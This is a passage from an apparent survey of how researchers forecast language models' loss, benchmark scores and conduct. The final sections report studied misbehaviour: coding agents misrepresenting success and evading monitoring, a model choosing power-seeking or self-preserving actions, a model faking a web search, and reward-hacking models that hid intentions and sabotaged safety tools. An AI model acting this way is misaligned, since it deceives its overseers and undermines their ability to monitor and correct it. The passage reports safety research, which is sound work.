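A power law in N is an exponential decay in ln N, because N^(−α) equals e^(−α ln N). Fitting a sum of power laws is therefore much like fitting the sum of the two decays in the flask, where the readings determined the total well and the individual rates poorly. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) makes the same comparison. It derives a formula with three power laws in model size and finds that tiny errors in the losses can change the coefficients enormously if the test models cover a narrow range of sizes.

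Some trade-offs are between a coefficient and its own exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that runs over a small range mainly determine the whole term A/N^α, not A or α individually. Comparing two training methods by their fitted exponents is therefore unreliable, because a slight change in the data can alter the result. The floor, E, can also trade off against an exponent. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), setting E to a different value mainly rescaled the size exponent.

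Other trade-offs come from the choice of runs. Many studies train all their small models at one ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose the ratio is 27 and both exponents are 1/3. The formula then simplifies to E + (A + B/3)/N^(1/3), so the runs determine A + B/3 but neither A nor B. If the sum is 600, A and B could be 500 and 300, or 300 and 900. Both pairs predict the same loss for every model trained at that ratio. But at 1,000 tokens per parameter, the loss of a model with a billion parameters would be 0.53 above the floor, E, under the first pair and 0.39 under the second.

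Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that nearly equal exponents cause almost the same problem, and call a model with this problem "sloppy". They trained about 1,900 small models to see how much it matters. One set of runs used twelve fixed tokens-per-parameter ratios between 1 and 5, and the other combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data. Formulas fitted to the fixed-ratio set explained more of the variation in the runs they were fitted to (98.5%, against 95.3% for the other set) but less in new runs (83.7% against 93.2%). On Wikipedia text, one fit to the fixed-ratio set implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while one fit to the other set implied C^0.68.

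These models had at most 77 million parameters, and the advantage did not clearly carry over to larger ones. In five public collections of fully trained models, the more varied runs did better in only 47% of the comparisons. Hoffmann's runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341 and pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues propose, so a narrow choice of ratios does not explain the Chinchilla error either.

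Compensation can also protect a forecast from mistakes in the data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper are ambiguous by up to 15.2%. When they refitted the formula under three readings of the counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 in all three. If every count is off by the same factor, a change in A absorbs the error. Omitting or adding a fixed number of parameters does more harm, because it distorts the counts of small models more than those of large ones. Developers can introduce such an error by leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Subtracting or adding up to about 40 million parameters moved α between 0.20 and 0.48, and made the best ratio drift as the budget grew.

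### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Scaling-law formulas with different coefficients can fit the same runs equally well and still give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and those for Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the formula by the standard method, searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The highest and lowest estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set of runs.

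Part of this spread arose because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. A better search would not always solve the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed about the computing power by a factor of 75. The disagreement about loss is much smaller, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. A developer can therefore expect a fairly narrow forecast of the loss a planned run will reach, but may get a very wide estimate of the computing power needed to reach a target loss.

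As a remedy, Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the highest and lowest forecasts among all the good fits. Their method divides the possible coefficients into boxes, discards every box in which no combination could fit well enough, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. Finding each end of the range takes about a minute for a formula with three coefficients, but it still takes too much computation for the five-coefficient formula at the precision required. The range also leaves out random variation between training runs, since each measured loss came from a single random seed.

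### Where the exponents come from

A theory that supplied α and β in advance would leave fewer coefficients to estimate. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two properties of the training text. First, they find that the statistical link between two tokens weakens roughly as n^(−c), where n is the distance between them. Second, the next token becomes less unpredictable as more of the preceding text is known, and its unpredictability above the minimum shrinks roughly as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens.

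The argument is that more data lets a model use text from further back. In a sample of P tokens, the measured links have random noise of about 1/√P. A link between tokens n apart is detectable only if its strength, n^(−c), exceeds that noise, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use all the text within that distance, the remaining loss falls as P^(−γ/(2c)).

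For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, c is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should extend the usable distance 3.7-fold and cut the loss above the floor by about a third. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, and the losses agreed well with both predictions, with no numbers adjusted to improve the match. Measuring γ did require trained models, but different architectures gave similar values. The test covers usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, far less than current models handle.

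Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for almost the opposite view, that the exponents are the same for all current language models and only the coefficients vary. They propose three mechanisms:

- As a model's predictions become more confident, the corrections it receives in training shrink, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
- A model represents more concepts than its layers have dimensions. The resulting interference falls in proportion to the width of the layers.
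- Successive layers average out one another's errors, which fall in proportion to the number of layers.

If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the size exponent is also 1/3. With these exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times as much computing power.

When Liu and Gore left the exponents free, they found a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01 in the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They found exponents of 0.35 ± 0.01 for data and 0.30 ± 0.01 for size in Farseer, another family of models. These values are close to 1/3, although the last is about three standard errors below it. The fits exclude the least-trained runs, which don't follow the pattern. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis and suggest that exponents like those of Cagnetta and colleagues may apply to an earlier stage of training.

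Fixing the exponents makes the coefficients look far more certain. With both exponents set to 1/3, the Chinchilla data give a data coefficient of 1,076 ± 8, compared with 2,085 ± 1,293 in the five-coefficient fit. But the extra precision depends on that assumption about the exponents. Liu and Gore fitted the same data both with a single size term and with separate terms for width and depth. The first fit implies about 24 tokens per parameter and the second 36 ± 2, so changing the formula shifts the result by much more than the stated uncertainty. The two fits still predict nearly the same loss, 1.95 and 1.96, for a model of Chinchilla's size and the ideal shape.

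### What a loss forecast omits and what breaks it

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would reveal little about a model's particular abilities or conduct. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by 0.0002, far less than the gap between the printed and corrected forecasts for Chinchilla. A harmful habit that appears only on rare prompts would also barely change the average. The formula also describes a model at the end of its main training, before developers fine-tune it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Forecasting a benchmark score requires a second prediction, from loss to score, which adds its own errors.

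The forecast also assumes that the large run will resemble the small ones. Changing the training data can change every coefficient. Liu and Gore estimate a floor of 1.54 for Farseer and about 1.77 for Chinchilla, so a developer who used Chinchilla's floor to forecast a Farseer model's loss would be off by more than 0.2 at any size. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

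Scaling-law fits also depend on details of the training method. An earlier scaling law, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), gave a different way to divide a budget than Chinchilla did. Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to small differences, such as how quickly the learning rate rises at the start of training and whether researchers retune the settings for each model size. The formula can fail even within a single study. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some large models in that part of the chart had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar budgets.

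How much a change in architecture or training method affects the forecast's accuracy depends on whether it alters the coefficients or the exponents. Liu and Gore expect new architectures, such as those that use only part of the network for each token, to change only the coefficients. They also cite Muon, a newer optimisation method that seems to speed up training by a constant factor. If they are right, a few small runs with the new method would be enough to correct the forecast, because a coefficient that is 10% too high makes its term 10% too high at every scale. The error from a wrong exponent, however, grows with the extrapolation. If β is too low by 0.05, the predicted data term will be 41% too high after a thousandfold increase in data, even if the formula was exactly right for the small runs.

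## Forecasting benchmark scores and capabilities: the record

Benchmark scores are more informative than the loss about what a model can do, but harder to forecast. The difficulty depends on the task, the scoring rule, and what stays the same between the small models and the large one.

### From computing power to a score

Most forecasts of benchmark scores take two steps. The developer first uses a scaling law to predict the loss, then predicts the score from the loss with a curve fitted to smaller models. The curve is usually S-shaped, because a weak model scores no better than a guesser and a strong one can't exceed 100%. A common form is

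score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, L₀ is the loss halfway up the rise, and k is the steepness. On a test with four options per question, b is 25% and a is 75%. If k is 10, a model with a loss of exactly L₀ scores 62.5%, and one with a loss 0.03 higher scores 56.9%. The printed and corrected forecasts for Chinchilla differed by about 0.03, so an error that looks negligible in the loss can cost more than five points on a benchmark. At the flat ends of the curve, the same error would hardly matter.

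The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose a model reaches Q = 0.37 and α is 0.3. Ten times as much computing power raises Q to 0.61, and a hundred times as much raises it to 0.78. On a four-option test, these are scores of 53%, 71% and 83%.

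Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. They report two averages for the formula's relative error, 1.96% in a comparison of methods and 4.72% in a breakdown by benchmark. The two-step method's error was 6.4% or 6.7%, depending on the shape of the second curve. They say the second step magnifies errors from the first.

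This is good accuracy over a short extrapolation. The error on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6% on a science quiz to 13.4% on a programming test. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, so a developer can't use the formula for an ability that all her small models lack. The formula also holds only for a fixed mixture of training data. Models trained only on general web text stayed at chance level on code and mathematics.

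### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Under some scoring rules, a model's score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves, then rise sharply. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right, each with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%.

Researchers call abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models "emergent", and they dispute how many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarises the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the metric sometimes makes the jump disappear, but Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks remained "stubbornly emergent".

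The loss on the correct answer is a smoother measure than accuracy. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested a model that never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its loss on the correct answers still followed a simple curve throughout training. A forecaster can use such a measure to detect progress early, but a user who needs all ten tokens right still cares about when accuracy jumps. To predict that jump, the forecaster has to convert the loss back into accuracy, which still rises steeply over part of the curve.

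### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the score rose in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 included tasks on which larger models did worse, tasks with erratic or no visible progress, and tasks on which scores improved suddenly.

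The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, larger models sometimes did worse in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in another group's. On one task, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give the better score at a given loss.

The 39% depends on which 46 tasks Gadre and colleagues happened to include and on the demanding standard of a straight line, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. These choices explain part of the gap between this result and that of Krajewski and colleagues, who kept one training recipe, chose twelve popular benchmarks and dropped the runs near chance level. A developer who can arrange the same conditions as Krajewski and colleagues can expect similar accuracy, at least for modest extrapolations, but should first check that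 a task follows a curve at all if it was picked at random.

If no single formula suits every task, researchers can train a neural network to recognise the patterns instead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained such a network on 9,504 records of how a model's score on one task changed during training. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 words of test text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true loss from later in the run.

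About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a flexible model that uses past scores. The detailed word probabilities accounted for the rest, and adding the average loss to past scores did not help. A model's past scores on a task were therefore more useful here than its loss. The forecaster was also quite well calibrated, as its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. However, it works only once a run is a fifth complete, so developers can't use it to decide whether to start one. It was also tested only on multiple-choice and similar tasks, with models of at most 12 billion parameters.

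### When equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this on more than 6,000 saved models. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then changed one feature at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. The curve changed little when they varied the model size, the training settings or the way text was split into tokens, or when they replaced the transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

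When the data are fixed, one number summarises most of the effect of size, architecture and training settings on a model's abilities. The evidence comes from fairly small models and is averaged over several benchmarks, so a particular task can still depart from the pattern.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this correspondence to study how little compute a developer needs to compare two designs. They fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The laws' reliability depended mostly on how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate, chosen before training) they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no reliable law appeared. With 64 a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings and larger ones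 much less so, which explains why many researchers had concluded that small experiments don't transfer to large ones.

Even well-tuned small models support only short extrapolations. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. They also compared two transformer designs, one of which looked better at every size they tested. Their forecast of whether it would stay ahead at much larger sizes changed depending on whether they assumed that both designs had the same floor.

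The correspondence also applies only to models fresh from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or giving helpful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists examples with scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

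| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have missed most of these differences.

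The question matters in practice because OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to use loss as a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put it to use. The table is consistent with this, since reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. But it shows that forecasting usable ability requires an input besides loss.

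### Many benchmarks, one number

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise a long list of scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to make forecasts without training any models. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best preserve the differences between models (the procedure is described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). They then fitted S-shaped curves relating these numbers to performance on harder tasks. Curves fitted only to the weaker models predicted how stronger ones would do, including on some supposedly emergent abilities. These forecasts were more accurate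 than ones based on computing power or parameter count.

The approach works partly because developers differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of computing power. Those differences make a formula based on computing power less accurate, but benchmark scores already reflect them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go down to a single number. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume

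score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is high if the questions are about equally hard, and low if they range from easy to very hard. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5, GPT-4o (capability 1.77) would score 24%, GPT-4.5 (2.09) would score 61%, and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 96%. Steady growth in capability can therefore raise scores on a benchmark from low to nearly perfect within a few model releases.

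Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Without a further constraint, the slopes, capabilities and difficulties are not identifiable, for the same reason as a and b in the toy formula. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty. To settle the scale, they fixed the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. The forecasts are the same whichever benchmark they choose.

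On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also predicted models' "time horizons", which were not part of the fit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a human would need. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

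Other evidence suggests that the number doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an index built from a different set of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.95 over 118 model versions. But strong and weak models differ so much that almost any two sensible rankings would agree fairly well.

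A single index score doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham (2025) in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was general ability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", for strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, so it describes models at their best. It also measures only capability, so a dishonest model could score as high as an honest one.

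### Trends and outcomes

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had grown by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test whether this trend could be used for forecasting, they extended a line fitted only to data from before September 2024, a cutoff they chose as the hardest case. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models such as o1 arrived, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

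Epoch AI later estimated that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year.

The break matters for their longest forecast, a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. The forecast assumes capability grows by 0.55 units a year, a rate that averages over the slow and fast periods. If the faster pace continued, capability would be about 0.4 units higher, and the time horizon would be almost five times as long by their conversion formula.

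An early result agreed with the slower trend. The Epoch index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November 2025, three months after GPT-5, and scored 154.0, close to the 153.7 that the trend implied. But the error range on its score, 151.5 to 158.4, fits any growth rate between about 5 and 30 points a year.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a more severe test. The best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The formula of Ho and colleagues can be used to forecast scores on this benchmark from a trend in capability, but only if the benchmark's slope is known. The table shows the forecast for 14 months after launch, starting from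 5%.

| Slope of the benchmark | Capability grows 0.55 a year | Capability grows 0.69 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 57% | 75% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% |

Early scores could not determine the slope. A model with a capability of 2.5 would score 5% whether the slope was 3 and the difficulty 3.5, or the slope was 10 and the difficulty 2.8. Ordinary growth in capability is therefore compatible with the outcome, but it was equally compatible with a score of 27%. The calculation was also made after the event, so it can't count as a successful forecast. Ho and colleagues did make a vaguer successful forecast in 2025, when they warned that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still scored near the bottom.

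At 97.6%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities tested by METR are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Forecasts of the loss by date have failed too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extended the earlier trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, but the loss fell by nearly 0.12. The error is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 (0.99) to GPT-4 (0.91) reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*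 (2026).

This break doesn't contradict the scaling laws in the previous section, which relate loss to model size and data, not to dates. A developer with better methods or a larger budget can move down the curve faster or shift to a lower one.

Pachocki also forecasts abilities from the loss. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Without a list of those capabilities, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

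### What computing power buys

A formula that predicts ability from computing power goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this drift on about 7,000 released models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining computation. This score shows what a skilled team can get from that much pretraining plus any later fine-tuning. They then checked whether curves fitted to models from one period held for models from the next.

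On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This was a modest success, because the periods were only a few months long and a flat line that ignored computing power missed by just 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Still, the upper limit rose steadily with computing power, even though individual models before fine-tuning often scored lower than others trained with less.

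Hard mathematics was the main exception. The top mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, the top score rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Three combined factors explained about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks, but only the first rose clearly with computing power. Forecasts based on computing power are therefore safer for general ability and broad knowledge than for mathematics.

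Ho and colleagues estimate the drift for overall capability using the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is the number of operations in training, k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, they estimate k at 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so the computation needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction, mainly because the three families gave different values of k.

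If these figures are taken at face value, better methods account for slightly more than half of the yearly growth of 0.55. Kaplan goes further and says algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

If fitted to 2024 models, the formula would underestimate a 2026 model by about 0.6 units, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Correcting for this would require forecasting b, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet and can change abruptly, as it did with reasoning models.

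Outsiders also have trouble estimating F, because developers rarely publish it. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. With k at 0.168, an estimate three times too high raises the predicted capability by 0.18 units, about four months of progress at the usual pace. If the error also affects the models used in the fit, it makes the methods look worse than they are.

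Computing power may still be a useful input if the measure includes the experiments that lead to better methods, which the number of operations in the final training run leaves out. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because developers need it for those experiments.

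## Forecasting conduct from behavioural tests

A capability score measures what a model can do, but not how often it will flatter a user, hide a mistake or break a rule. Developers usually forecast conduct by putting a model in many test situations and counting how often it behaves in these ways. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

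### What a clean test can rule out

A developer who sends a model 1,000 test queries and sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. After n tests with no failures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million queries without a failure.

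Common misconduct is much easier to measure than rare misconduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions, and it seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. With a sample that large, chance alone would shift a 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

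Even a few examples of a rare behaviour are hard to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods that train a model to produce likely examples of a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier method beat a simple baseline, which samples ordinary responses until it has enough real examples and then trains on those.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer could get a dangerous one if asked again. Counting failures discards information about how likely that is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of it by using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to the query shows the behaviour in question. If 3 in 1,000 answers to a query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%, but a tester who asked only once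 would probably record a pass.

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. They then borrow a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, if S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then ln S follows a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. For the score that only one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so ln(1/n) = aψ + b. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

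−ln Q(n) = c/nᵏ

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). Krajewski and colleagues used a formula of the same form for benchmark accuracy, with computing power in place of the number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between those two points −ln Q falls by a third, so the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

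| Number of queries | −ln Q | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who sent each test query once would almost certainly have seen no failures. But among a million queries, she should expect to find a query that fails about once in every 15 attempts.

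Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In their main experiments, each query asked for instructions to make one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

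The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large, though the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

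A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for key information. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average. Jones and colleagues also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set a model's role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between an ordinary action and one that would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The method's average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was small in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no tested prompt had made the model favour the bad option. There its error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the bell curve.

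These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. A larger sample doesn't help with this, as the 2023 and 2024 prompts in the first section showed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which could improve the inputs to the extrapolation but would not make the queries more representative.

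### Replaying real conversations

Reusing past queries is one way to get test queries that resemble future ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The team fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the misbehaviour rates after release, but made the comparison for earlier models in retrospect.

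Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that have caused trouble before. On the categories they cover, these tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for replay. The difficult prompts were a poor guide to whether failures would become more common, though they may be good for finding failures.

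Williams and colleagues found, though, that a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as replay on GPT-5.4. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. It was more useful where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was closer for 8 of the 11 categories in that group. Misbehaviour rates therefore tend to persist from one version to the next, which is itself a coarse regularity. This persistence may also explain much of the 0.91 correlation, since some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others.

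The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that unrepresentative user messages could not cause errors. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

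Replay works best with private data. Its average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

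Replay requires a finished model, but developers also want to predict, before fine-tuning a model, how the training will change its conduct on other tasks. The change can be surprising. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

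Something similar can happen in ordinary development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

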